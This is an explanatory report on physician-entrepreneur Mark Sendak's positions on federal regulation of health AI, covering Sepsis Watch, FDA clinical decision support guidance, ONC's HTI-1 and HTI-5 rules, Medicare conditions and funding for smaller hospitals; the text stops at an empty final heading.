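# Mark Sendak's views on federal regulation and oversight of health AI

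## Who is Mark Sendak, and which federal bodies oversee health AI?

Mark Sendak is an American physician and data scientist who spent more than ten years building AI tools for patient care at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. He now runs Vega Health, a company that sells such tools to other hospitals. He supports federal rules that make developers disclose how their products work. He has told Congress that Medicare, the federal insurance program for people over 65 and some people with disabilities, could require hospitals to follow good practice when they use AI. He also wants public money to help weaker hospitals reach that standard, and he opposes central control over which products reach the market.

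Much of what he has said about federal policy is in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), the printed record of a hearing on February 8, 2024. His reasons come from his earlier work at Duke.

### Duke and Sepsis Watch

Sendak studied mathematics and health policy before his medical training. He led population health and data science at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, an in-house group that develops new ways of delivering care. In *Written Testimony*, the statement he prepared for the Senate, he said the institute's team had put more than 20 AI technologies into clinical care since 2013 and had incubated four companies to sell products from Duke. The team also introduced Model Facts labels, which give clinicians a one-page summary of an AI tool.

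Sendak's usual example is Sepsis Watch. Sepsis is a dangerous whole-body reaction to an infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. The tool estimates a patient's risk of becoming septic within the next 36 hours, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*, an account by a member of the project team. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, a 2020 paper by Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, explains that the model uses vital signs, laboratory results, medications and medical history from the electronic health record to produce a score between 0 and 1 every hour. Separate code checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis.

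Staff decide how to act on the score. A nurse from the rapid response team, which attends to deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, watches the list on a tablet and phones the emergency physician about everyone who meets the criteria for sepsis or is at high risk of it. The nurse can move a patient to the treatment list only after the physician confirms the diagnosis. That list tracks whether staff have done the recommended tests and given the recommended drugs at three and six hours. In testing, about 14 patients a day met the criteria and about 7 were at high risk.

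Duke gave the job to these nurses because earlier alert systems had worn out front-line staff with alarms and had not improved outcomes. Sendak and colleagues estimate that staff spent about 8,000 hours on the new arrangement, not counting the students and clinical fellows who helped. The nurses had had little contact with emergency physicians, so in the month before the November 2018 launch the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relations between the two groups.

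Sendak told the senators that Duke "dramatically improved" its sepsis care. The institute reports that during the six-month pilot, compliance with the three-hour treatment steps was twice the average of the previous two years. That is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after comparison at one hospital and doesn't show whether fewer patients died. The 2020 paper has no data on clinical impact.

### The transfer that failed, and Vega Health

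In 2018 a mentor asked Sendak how to get AI "out of the ivory tower." Duke Health wanted to license Sepsis Watch to health systems across the country, but the model that had worked at Duke stalled at the first outside site. Sendak told the story in June 2026 to Cowan and Co Ting Keh (2026) in *Meet the co-founder of Vega Health*, an interview on the website of Bessemer Venture Partners, the investment firm that backs his company. He said the model stalled "not because the technology failed, but because everything around it did." He blamed poor support during installation, a poor fit with staff routines, and incentives that give vendors little reason to care what happens after the sale.

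He did not name the site or give any figures, and he was explaining to his own backers why his company should exist. His account is an anecdote, though some of it can be checked against research. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), including Sendak, ran Sepsis Watch on the records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5. Sepsis Watch got between 0.906 and 0.960, so at least its ability to distinguish between these patients held up in Ohio.

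Even when a model has a good AUROC, a hospital still has to choose an alert threshold and have someone answer the alerts. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, the preprint of the same study, Valan, Prakash and colleagues calculated that if each department set its threshold so that one alert in five was correct, the model would catch 76 percent of sepsis cases at the largest department and 27 percent at one of the small standalone ones. The researchers used stored records, so no nurse or doctor at Summa acted on a score, and the study can't show whether the tool would have helped patients there. In the interview, Sendak does not say whether Summa was also the site of the failed transfer.

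Other models have performed less well at new sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated a sepsis model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, across 227,091 hospital stays at four large US health systems. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but it produced many false alarms and results varied widely between institutions. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients. This study is better evidence for local testing than Sendak's own story because it comes from live use of a product that hundreds of hospitals have installed. His story raises a separate concern, that even an accurate model can fail.

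Sendak first responded through nonprofit work. In 2021 he helped launch the Health AI Partnership, which was working with 20 organizations by the time of the hearing. It interviews their leaders, runs workshops on real cases and publishes guides to practical problems, such as how to evaluate a product from an outside vendor. In the 2026 interview, he said the Partnership had built a community but could not solve the last stage of getting a tool to work in a community or rural hospital. He remains its co-lead and also heads Vega, according to *Dr. Mark Sendak, MD, MPP*, a speaker's biography from Hamad Medical Corporation.

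Vega Health, the commercial response, launched in October 2025, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Vega Health to Help Health Systems Vet, Commercialize AI Solutions* (2025). Axios' *Durham startup wants to help health care systems navigate AI* (2025) reported that it had $4 million from Bessemer. The company installs a software platform inside a hospital's systems, offers a marketplace of AI tools that run on it, and tracks whether the tools help. The opening catalog had about a dozen models from Duke, including Sepsis Watch. Hospitals pay a subscription plus a price for each tool, which Vega splits with the tool's developer, according to GrepBeat's *Durham’s Vega Health Connects Healthcare Systems and AI Developers* (2025). Vega began with mid-sized health systems. By June 2026, Sendak was describing his market as the 93 percent of American hospitals that most AI companies ignore while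 competing for about 400 hospitals with ties to elite universities.

Vega was founded after Sendak testified. It earns money from the kind of help he told senators most hospitals lack, and it takes a share of the sales of tools whose performance it evaluates. These financial interests are relevant to his more recent remarks.

### What FDA, ONC and CMS can require

Three agencies within the Department of Health and Human Services have some authority over a sepsis-prediction tool. Roughly, one oversees the company that makes the tool, one oversees the company that supplies the hospital's record software, and one oversees the hospital.

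The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. If a sepsis predictor counts as a device, its maker may need FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of FDA's January 2026 guidance, lists four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, support a professional's decision, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

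Duke's team worked with regulatory officials to ensure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support rather than a diagnostic device. A company selling a sepsis alert today should probably not expect the same treatment. FDA's guidance still classifies software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours as a device, and the CITI Program lists sepsis alerts among the time-critical alarms that FDA treats as devices. FDA deleted an explicit line about time-critical decisions from the 2026 version, but Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that this does not loosen the rules, because the examples still treat such software as a device. The guidance is not legally binding, and FDA mostly regulates the product, not whether a hospital has a nurse available to use it.

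The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, also called ASTP/ONC) certifies electronic record software. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs, so vendors have good reason to seek certification. ONC used this leverage in HTI-1, a rule it finalized in December 2023. From January 2025, a vendor whose certified software offered a sepsis alert had to give users 31 pieces of information about the alert, including who funded it, what data it was trained on and how well it performed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) makes clear that this duty covers only tools that a developer supplies as part of certified software. It does not apply to a hospital that builds its own tool, as Duke did.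 HTI-1 also set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could disclose poor performance and keep selling the tool.

On October 26, 2026, ONC finalized another rule, HTI-5, that eliminates the AI disclosure requirements, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), sets the effective date at 60 days after its October 28 publication, but a few provisions take effect on January 1, 2027.

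The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. It decides what Medicare pays for, but it cannot approve a sepsis model or order its maker to withdraw it. CMS also sets conditions of participation, the requirements a hospital must meet to take part in Medicare, and few hospitals can afford to go without Medicare patients. At the 2024 hearing, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, suggested using Medicare certification to make hospitals plan how they will vet and monitor AI tools. By then, CMS already allowed private Medicare Advantage plans to use algorithms in coverage decisions but required a medical professional to review each decision.

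CMS can also influence AI without mentioning it. When Duke began work on Sepsis Watch in 2016, CMS was moving toward publishing hospitals' results on SEP-1, a measure of how often they complete the recommended sepsis treatment on time. Duke University Hospital was scoring poorly. The team designed the Sepsis Watch model to find sepsis early enough for staff to finish the steps that SEP-1 counts.

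### The hearing of February 2024

The Finance Committee handles Medicare and Medicaid, which helps explain why Sendak testified more about Medicare than about FDA. The committee's chairman, Ron Wyden of Oregon, opened the hearing by saying it would focus on AI in federal health programs. He worried about algorithms that discriminate against patients and complained that the health department "does not, as of today, really oversee the use of these systems."

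Five witnesses testified. Peter Shen of Siemens Healthineers, which makes medical imaging equipment and related AI, asked for more predictable Medicare payment. Sendak spoke second. Mello wanted Congress to require review processes in hospitals and to fund assurance labs, outside laboratories that would test AI products for many hospitals. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley whose research had exposed racial bias in a widely used algorithm, called for independent evaluation and for labels that state exactly what an algorithm predicts. Katherine Baicker, a health economist and the provost of the University of Chicago, spoke last and argued for rigorous testing and public investment in linking data.

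Sendak began by saying that his views were his own and might not reflect those of his employer, then Duke, or of "the multi-institutional partnership I help lead." Shortly afterwards he told the senators that he was speaking "primarily as the co-lead of Health AI Partnership." These statements are slightly at odds, but he most likely meant that he was drawing on the Partnership's experience without speaking for its members. His recommendations are therefore his own, not those of Duke or the other institutions.

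After the hearing, Senators Wyden, Chuck Grassley, John Cornyn, John Thune and Sheldon Whitehouse sent him written questions. His replies fill about seven pages of the Senate Finance Committee record and are far more specific than his opening statement. His objection to "tight, central control over market access" comes from his answer to Thune, although Thune had asked how a network of experienced hospitals might help the rest.

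## What does he want FDA and the HTI-1 rule to require?

Sendak has said a lot about what AI companies should disclose but fairly little about what FDA should do. He wants companies to do much more than HTI-1 requires by telling both hospitals and the public how their tools work, publishing reports of harm, and helping hospitals with testing. He and ten co-authors have argued that FDA's guidance on decision support forces hospitals to trade off compliance against patient safety. He doesn't think every technology needs FDA clearance.

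### FDA's test for decision support

Software is exempt from device regulation only if it meets all four conditions that Congress set in 2016. The fourth, independent review, is probably the hardest for AI to meet. The maker must not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on the software's recommendation, as quoted in *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*. A checklist that adds up points for fever and a fast pulse easily meets this condition because a doctor can redo the sum, but nobody at the bedside can easily retrace how a deep learning model like Sepsis Watch reached its score.

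In guidance dated September 28, 2022, FDA interpreted these conditions strictly. *Analysis of Devices Authorized by the FDA for Clinical Decision Support* reports that the guidance suggested FDA would regulate most tools for critical illness because the decisions are time-sensitive. Software that gave one specific recommendation was also more likely to count as a device than software that offered a list of options, as KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) explains. TechTarget reported that FDA's list of devices included software to predict sepsis, identify deteriorating patients, forecast heart failure hospitalizations and flag possible opioid addiction.

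The guidance drew objections almost immediately. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned FDA to withdraw it, and some lawyers argued that it contradicted the 2016 law, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, warned that treating advanced tools as devices could keep them out of electronic record systems, where they would be most useful.

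FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) describes the new version as more detailed, with more examples and more enforcement discretion. Enforcement discretion means that FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against a product, even if it is legally a device. The change mainly benefits software that gives a single recommendation. According to KevinMD, developers had been adding extra options to their outputs even when only one was clinically appropriate. They can now show only that one, provided that the clinician can check the logic, data and guidelines behind it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA now also emphasizes keeping this background information relevant to the decision and avoiding information overload.

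None of this does much for a sepsis alert, which would probably still count as a device.

### The conflict for hospitals

Sendak's main work on FDA came between the two versions. In *Strengthening the use of artificial intelligence within healthcare delivery organizations* (2024), Sendak, Liu and colleagues used sepsis as a case study of the position the 2022 guidance had put the country's 6,129 hospitals in. Sepsis alerts were widely and routinely used, but FDA had cleared none of the commercially available ones as a medical device. No hospital had publicly disclosed turning its alert off over compliance, and FDA had not publicly taken action against any hospital for using one.

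A hospital that took the guidance seriously therefore had no cleared product to switch to. It could turn off its alert and perhaps miss patients with sepsis, or leave it running, as hospitals seem to have done, and hope that FDA continued to do nothing.

This argument is stronger on compliance than on safety. Leaving thousands of hospitals to rely on an agency's inaction would be bad policy. But the claim that patients would suffer if a hospital switched off its alert holds only if the alert helps them, and some alerts, like Duke's own earlier ones, do not. No hospital has announced a shutdown, which is unsurprising because a hospital that did so would be admitting that it had used an uncleared device.

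The abstract mentions "multiple policy interventions" that would let hospitals keep using AI while meeting FDA's concerns about safety, efficacy and equity, but it names none of them. Sendak's written answers to the senators don't propose any FDA reforms either, even though Senator Thune raised FDA's pathway for software devices in his question. *Bridging the gap*, a separate viewpoint from researchers at MIT, describes much the same ambiguity and offers more specific remedies: public disclosure of decision support software, structured talks between industry and FDA, and updates to the guidance. Those are not Sendak's proposals, though the first is close to what he has asked for elsewhere.

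One of the paper's facts is out of date, because in May 2026 FDA cleared a sepsis tool from Bayesian Health, a company founded by the Johns Hopkins professor Suchi Saria. epocrates (2026) reported that no other cleared product monitors patients for sepsis before a clinician suspects it, and that hospitals using the tool can apply for an extra Medicare payment meant to offset its cost. Saria told MedCity News (2026) that the company had spent years working with FDA on definitions of sepsis, validation in different hospitals, the risks of missed cases and alert fatigue, and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale. Hospitals worried about compliance can now buy a cleared tool, but the thousands already running uncleared alerts are in much the same position as before.

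### "Not some purist"

Saria believes that any AI tool affecting patient care should face this level of scrutiny. As of May 2025, Sendak disagreed. He told Elion's chief executive in an interview that he was not "some purist" who thinks every technology needs FDA clearance and validation at multiple sites (Guelich, 2025).

For models that predict whether a patient has a condition, which is the kind he builds, he felt "very strongly" that hospitals need to validate the model, monitor it over time and evaluate it again at each new site. He was more relaxed about AI scribes, which draft a clinician's notes from a recording of the visit. His wife, a pediatrician, likes hers because it cuts the paperwork she does at home in the evening. He said this benefit counts even if no formal evaluation supports it.

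This is a sensible way to ration effort. A wrong sepsis score can send a nurse to the wrong patient within minutes, while a doctor can read a draft note before signing it. This approach also roughly matches FDA's. Covington says FDA has signaled that it considers some documentation software administrative support, although it remains unclear where the line falls for newer tools. Still, one satisfied user is weak evidence, and a scribe can put errors into a patient's record that later clinicians rely on. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which lists Sendak last of 47 authors, mentions mixed results on whether scribes are worthwhile.

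The same paper contains the sharpest criticism of product regulation in anything Sendak has co-written. The authors object to "one-size-fits-all compliance," which limits the AI products companies can sell and makes hospitals share the burden of proving them safe. They call it crude because it focuses on the product and neglects the work of putting it into use. As evidence, they cite research in which the same kind of sepsis support reduced deaths in one setting and had no effect in another.

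That is a good reason to think FDA clearance is insufficient, but a weaker reason to think it is unnecessary, since a bad model will fail wherever a hospital installs it. FDA may also be starting to address this concern. Its 2026 priorities include new frameworks for evaluating how products perform in real use, according to Scott's *AI as health care*, a law firm's commentary.

### What HTI-1 asks for, and the label from Duke

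Sendak has been much more definite about disclosure. In 2020, before the government had a disclosure rule, his team published the Model Facts label, with Sepsis Watch as the example. It describes for clinicians what the model predicts, for whom, how well, and when to ignore it. HTI-1's 31 items include most of the same information and add more, mainly on fairness and maintenance.

| HTI-1 requires | Model Facts label (2020) |
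|---|---|
| Developer's contact details, source of funding, type of output | Output and contact details, but no field for funding |
| Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | Target population, plus directions for use |
| Uses to avoid, known risks and limitations | A section of warnings |
| Who was in the training data, and whether race, sex and similar facts were inputs | Source, place and dates of the data, but no demographic breakdown |
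| Steps taken to make the tool fair and reduce bias | No dedicated field |
| Where, how and by whom outside testing took place | Space for results from outside sites |
| Measures of accuracy and of fairness | Measures of accuracy only |
| Plans for monitoring, correction and updates | Advice on when to stop using the model |

In his written testimony, Sendak said that Duke's labels had "laid the groundwork" for ONC's rule. The overlap makes this plausible, but he cited the 2020 paper and ONC's web page on the rule without pointing to any passage in which ONC credits the label. Google researchers had proposed a similar document, the model card, in 2019. Duke can reasonably claim to have shown early on that a hospital could use such a label in practice, but it is much harder to know whether ONC would have written a different rule without it.

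### What he says companies owe

Senator Wyden asked Sendak which rules companies building health AI should follow. Sendak's answer, in the Senate Finance Committee record, would extend HTI-1 from tools supplied with certified record software to all companies that build and implement AI tools for health care. He also wanted these companies to inform the public, whereas HTI-1 requires disclosure only to the software's users. He said the information should include how the company built the tool, what it is for, how it fits into clinical work, what data went into it, and how to assess its effect on health inequity.

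Sendak also wants companies to give clinicians, patients and hospital leaders a way to report harm related to a tool. Companies should periodically publish these reports and what they did in response, and if they learn of a problem that could hurt patients, they should immediately tell everyone using the tool. HTI-1 has no comparable requirement, and FDA already has a reporting system for devices, so this would matter most for the many products that FDA does not treat as devices.

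Finally, Sendak wants companies to help hospitals test the tools they buy. In the sequence he described, the hospital first runs the tool on its own historical records. It then holds a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live patient data but the staff giving care don't see the results. If the tool goes into use, the hospital keeps monitoring it. At each stage, the company should advise on how well the tool must perform to move to the next stage or stay in use.

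An obvious weakness is that the seller would suggest the pass mark for its own product. Sendak's separate list of duties for hospitals offsets this somewhat, because hospitals would publish some of their test results and have their tools audited periodically. He did not say which federal agency would enforce the companies' duties or what would happen to a company that ignored them.

Sendak used firmer wording when Wyden turned to child welfare. Oregon had paused an AI screening tool after reports that it led to disproportionate referrals of Black families for neglect investigations, and Wyden asked what Congress should do about such tools. Sendak replied that Congress should "require" developers to disclose information and accept reports of harm, and "require" agencies to test, monitor and audit their tools and tell the public about high-risk ones. He had just said that health companies and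 hospitals "should" take nearly the same steps, with market incentives to help hospitals pay for them.

This difference may partly reflect the questions he was asked. Wyden asked what Congress needed to do about child welfare, while the health question was about what companies and providers should do. Sendak also told the committee that Medicare could make good AI practice a requirement for hospitals, so he did not oppose mandates in health care. But he consistently proposed money to help hospitals meet their duties, while for child welfare agencies he proposed only incentives for audits.

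### Testing for unequal effects

In his answers, Sendak also refers companies and agencies to Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL), a set of procedures for checking whether an AI tool will worsen inequities. The Health AI Partnership developed it by having leaders from health organizations present real tools they were evaluating, then collecting the steps that might reduce the risk at each stage, from choosing a product to monitoring it. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* (Sendak, Kim and colleagues, 2024) explains that hospitals had no standard procedures for checking this.

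He told Wyden that Congress "can require" health and human services organizations to carry out the HEAAL procedures for certain high-risk uses and to publish some of the results. He also said that the assessments are expensive and that Congress should provide incentives for them. The framework was then very new, and the title of the paper introducing it mentions only "preliminary testing." A federal mandate would have been premature, though a funded trial in a range of hospitals would have made sense.

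Sendak also pointed to a lack of evidence on disability bias. At the hearing, after Obermeyer described racial bias in algorithms affecting millions of patients, Sendak said his team had spent six months talking with a disability rights group. They had found almost no empirical studies of disability bias in algorithms already in use, although the law also protects disabled people from discrimination. If nobody has measured how a tool performs for disabled patients, a disclosure rule can at best reveal that gap. Sendak later told Senator Whitehouse that Rhode Island could start to fill it by using its all-payer claims database, which combines insurance records from across the state, to test AI products by disability status, demographic group and income.

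### Who is the disclosure for?

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, a former technology investor, brought a copy of the Model Facts label to the hearing. He worried that the first disclosure form to be widely adopted would become the standard even if it was bad, and he wanted to know whether patients should get a label.

Sendak took the first point to be about trade secrets. He said that four companies were selling algorithms licensed from Duke, and that all these algorithms had Model Facts labels in published papers. This is decent evidence that a company can disclose a good deal about an algorithm and still sell it, since the label reveals neither the code nor the fitted model. It doesn't show that companies could comfortably publish everything Sendak asked of them in his answers to Wyden, particularly the reports of harm. He mostly didn't address Warner's actual worry, which was about locking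 in a bad form.

Duke designed the label for clinicians who use a model. A committee deciding whether to buy the model needs different information, and so does one that meets a few times a year to decide whether to keep it. Sendak thought each of these decisions needed its own document.

Patients had almost no documents about the AI tools that health care providers used, which Sendak called a "huge gap." The only provider he knew of with a public inventory of its AI tools was the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Partnership was starting work on a Community Transparency Registry, with Duke as the first example, and planned to interview community members and run focus groups before writing anything for the public. Warner had also asked how Medicare might force some standardization, but he moved on to another witness before Sendak addressed the question.

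Fifteen months later, Sendak described how even professionals can struggle to understand what vendors disclose. The Partnership had given the sites it was helping a form for vendors to fill in. One site, a federally funded community clinic, replied that if a vendor completed the form, "I don't even know what the answers mean." Sendak told Guelich that large, well-resourced hospitals mostly struggle to put a tool into use, while poorer ones often lack the expertise to interpret the information.

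This evidence comes from only one clinic, but the problem is easy to believe. HTI-1 gave hospitals 31 answers but no standard for judging them. A longer form won't much help someone who doesn't know what a good AUROC is, or why it might be lower for their own patients. Sendak's own proposals have the same limit as the federal rule, which explains why he keeps pairing disclosure with technical help.

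### The repeal of HTI-1's disclosure rules

The federal government is now dropping its part of this. ONC proposed HTI-5, which ends the AI disclosures, in December 2025 and finalized it ten months later. Ranji's *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements* cites the proposal, along with FDA's looser guidance, as a sign of the administration's priorities for health AI.

The case for repeal is mostly about cost. Pennic put HTI-5's total compliance savings at $1.55 billion, though the AI provisions account for only part of that. Repeal would also end the odd practice of requiring a disclosure for a sepsis alert from a record vendor but not for a similar alert sold separately. The disclosures may also have helped less than ONC hoped if many clinics can't interpret them, as Sendak's own example suggests.

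The case against ending the disclosure rule seems stronger. Large hospitals employ people who can read these disclosures, and small clinics can ask an outside expert to read them. Without the rule, each hospital has to ask the vendor for the information itself, and small hospitals have the least bargaining power. The rule oddly covers record vendors but not other sellers, and because the same information is useful whoever sells the tool, it would be better to extend the duty to the others than to end it for record vendors. A cheaper rule might have kept only the dozen or so items that buyers use most.

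Neither Sendak nor the Health AI Partnership appears to have commented publicly on HTI-5. HTI-1 was about two months old when Sendak answered Wyden in 2024. He twice used it as the model for what developers should disclose, once for health care and once for child welfare.

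## How would he use Medicare, and what does he say smaller hospitals need?

Sendak suggested that Medicare could require hospitals to adopt AI safeguards in order to participate. He thought most hospitals couldn't meet this requirement without help, so his testimony focused more on what Congress should fund than on what it should require.

### A Medicare condition for AI

Medicare's conditions of participation already cover matters such as nursing and infection control. Sendak told the senators that they could "strengthen Medicare controls on the use of AI" by requiring hospitals to adopt the Health AI Partnership's "guardrails." He presented this as an option and didn't draft a rule, set a date or propose a penalty.

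The guardrails were the Partnership's own advice. By then it had interviewed close to 90 people, identified eight decision points in the life of an AI tool and published guides to 31 tasks. A condition tied to these guides would have made the advice of a group he co-leads a federal requirement. He was more flexible in his written answers, where he described the guides as one example of good practice and said an outside body would check whether hospitals followed good practice.

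*Facilitating Responsible Governance of Healthcare AI Tools* (Mello, 2024) gives a less detailed version. Hospitals would need a process for vetting any AI tool that affects patient care and a plan for monitoring it afterwards. Mello warned Congress not to write detailed standards into law, because nobody knows what the best ones will be in two years. She wanted experts to agree on standards first and Medicare to enforce them. The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that inspects hospitals for CMS, could develop a certification.

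In *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"*, Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024) suggested a similar enforcer, the Joint Commission, which could make sure hospitals validate AI tools before using them. Mello's rule would be easier to pass and update, but a hospital could satisfy it with a well-written plan that nobody follows. Faking compliance with Sendak's list of duties would be harder because it calls for test results, some of them public.

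### A community hospital buys a sepsis predictor

Sendak gave that list in his written answer to Senator Wyden, in the Senate Finance Committee record. Suppose a community hospital with a small IT department and no data scientist wants to buy a sepsis predictor. Sendak listed the duties and commented on funding, but he didn't specify staffing, so the middle column is an estimate that draws on Duke's experience.

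| Step | What the hospital would probably need | Who would pay under his proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Review and approve the tool, with extra scrutiny if it is high-risk | A committee that can understand the vendor's answers | Publicly funded training and outside advice |
| Test it on past records | An analyst to extract the data and a clinician to check who really had sepsis | "Market incentives" for testing systems, with help from the vendor |
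| Run a silent trial | A live feed from the record system and someone to compare scores with diagnoses | The same |
| Use it in patient care | Nurses to watch the scores and call doctors | Reimbursement for the tool, its installation and the staff |
| Monitor it continuously | Software that tracks performance and an analyst to investigate changes | "Market incentives" for testing systems |
| Publish some results, and any significant change in performance | Someone to prepare the figures | He doesn't say |
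| Audit it periodically | Good records and perhaps an outside auditor | "Market incentives" |
| Tell the public about high-risk tools | A plain notice that answers patients' questions | He doesn't say |

The test on past records would be well worth doing. In the Ohio study, Sepsis Watch caught a much smaller share of cases at a small emergency department than at the largest one, so a hospital that relied on the largest department's result could badly overestimate the share of its own cases the tool would catch.

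The silent trial would be harder for a small hospital. A hospital that sees two sepsis cases a week would have only about 26 in a three-month trial, too few to reliably distinguish a tool that catches 60 percent of cases from one that catches 80 percent. It would need a much longer trial or a way to pool results with similar hospitals.

Sendak and colleagues say that installing one model at one institution costs nearly $220,000, an estimate from a 2017 paper on Duke's kidney disease program. They add that repeating the work at every US hospital would cost nearly $40 million, but that figure is too low. At $220,000 each, $40 million would cover about 180 installations, and 6,000 hospitals would cost about $1.3 billion. The $40 million estimate may count large hospital systems instead of individual hospitals. The higher total strengthens his case for shared infrastructure.

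Sendak never explained what he meant by "market incentives" or how large they should be. In her answers to the committee, Mello was more specific and suggested grants, tax credits or higher payments for particular services.

### Why he wants funding as well as rules

In his testimony, Sendak compared the spread of AI to a highway. He said that guardrails "only serve the few organizations" already on it, while most hospitals still need an on-ramp. Those hospitals have very thin or negative margins and burned-out clinicians, and they get all their technical expertise from the companies that supply their record systems.

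Sendak used these facts to argue for public money. In his closing remarks, he asked for both Medicare controls and investment, and he said that putting them in place would take time.

By October 2025, Sendak was more definite that governments should build hospitals' capacity before imposing complex compliance duties, a position he argues with Gulamali and other colleagues. If governments require local testing before building that capacity, hospitals that can't do the tests will have to go without AI, and the gap between rich and poor hospitals will grow. With technical help, those hospitals could test the tools and use them.

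This worry is reasonable, but waiting also has drawbacks. The paper cites a study in which only 61 percent of hospitals tested most or all of their AI tools locally for accuracy, and 44 percent tested them for bias. In May 2025 Sendak told Guelich that he would "confidently guess" that 90 percent of hospitals and community health centers were "flying blind" in how they buy and govern AI. That doesn't fit well with the highway comparison, because hospitals that can't judge the AI they buy are already using it, and their patients need guardrails more than Duke's do.

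Medicare might do better to introduce the duties in two stages. Any hospital can keep a list of its AI tools, name someone responsible for each and switch off a tool that is causing harm, so Medicare could require those steps soon. It could require the expensive tests once help is available, starting with tests of high-risk tools like sepsis predictors.

Mello was less hopeful about what money could do. She told the committee it was unrealistic to expect small rural hospitals to develop much AI expertise in the near term, "even with financial help." She thought they could train staff and fit AI tools into their routines, while larger organizations did much of the technical evaluation. Sendak puts more weight on every hospital learning to govern its own AI, though under his plan outsiders would also do much of the technical work.

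### Three investments and a network of hubs

He asked Congress to invest in technical assistance, technology and training. The technology would be separate from electronic record systems and would let a hospital test many AI products at once and keep monitoring them. The training would teach clinical, technical and administrative leaders enough to govern AI locally.

Technical assistance would come through a national hub-and-spoke network. The hubs would be hospitals with a lot of AI experience, and the spokes would be hospitals with less. The hubs would agree on good practice and help the spokes. Sendak told Senator Thune that if one hub went offline, another could take over its work remotely, and that hubs could try different methods and copy whatever worked.

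Gulamali and colleagues add that hubs could also include technology companies, universities, insurers and law firms, and that each could specialize in a service, a disease or a type of hospital. A coordinating center would match hubs with spokes. The community hospital in the example could get help with its sepsis predictor from hospitals that already run one, and legal advice from another hub. The spokes would report problems back and share cheaper methods.

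Medicine already has networks like this. Sendak mentioned Project ECHO, which began in New Mexico and connects clinicians in places that lack specialists with specialists elsewhere. Sendak and colleagues also point to telestroke programs, which bring stroke centers' expertise to rural areas, and to networks that help small hospitals use antibiotics well.

The Partnership first published free guides, but Sendak told Senator Carper that these help only if a hospital has people with the time and background knowledge to use them. So the Partnership set up the Practice Network, which meets with each site several times a month to help it compare products, negotiate with vendors and design pilots. In May 2025 the network was supporting five sites. Sendak called scale "the hardest part," comparing those five sites with about 1,600 federally funded community health centers and 6,000 hospitals.

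### What the regional extension centers achieved

His main precedent is the program that helped doctors adopt electronic records. After 2009, Congress paid for 62 regional extension centers, which sent people to help small practices choose a record system, install it and use it properly. Sendak told Guelich that the centers had cost a billion dollars, but InformationWeek's *HHS Expands Health IT Regional Extension Centers' Mission* says ONC allotted $677 million, and Healthcare Dive gives a total of more than $700 million.

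*The Health IT Regional Extension Center Program*, the study by Lynch, Kendall and colleagues that Sendak cited to the Senate, says the program aimed to support 100,000 clinicians in small, rural and underserved practices. Healthcare Innovation's *HSR releases REC study* (2014) reports that by mid-2013 it had recruited almost 134,000 primary care providers, or 44 percent of the national total. ONC's *Advising Providers in All Phases of Electronic Health Record Implementation* puts enrollment at more than 157,000 in August 2015, with more than 146,000 of them using an electronic record. The program cost roughly $4,500 per enrolled provider, which seems cheap.

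It is harder to say how much of this the centers caused. The official study, American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016), found that 89 percent of participants adopted electronic records, compared with 58 percent of nonparticipants, according to Fierce Healthcare's *RECs had 'positive impact' on EHR adoption, MU*. Gulamali and colleagues take this as proof that financial incentives alone could not have achieved adoption everywhere. But practices chose whether to sign up, and those that did were probably already keener on electronic records. The centers probably caused some of the gap, since practical help matters a lot to a three-doctor practice, but the comparison can't show how much.

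The precedent also differs from AI in ways that would make his plan more expensive. The centers mainly served primary care practices, while many of the tools he has in mind run in hospitals. They worked alongside a federal investment in electronic records that Sendak, Gulamali and Balu put at $30 billion, so most of the money went to the records themselves. A practice needs the most help while installing a record system, but a hospital has to keep checking a sepsis predictor for as long as it uses it.

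Adoption is also a weak measure of success. The same three authors note that electronic records did little for hospitals' finances and that many health systems lost money on them. An AI program that counted installations could easily repeat that mistake. A better measure would be how many hospitals had tested their tools and how many had dropped one that didn't work.

### Paying for AI that works

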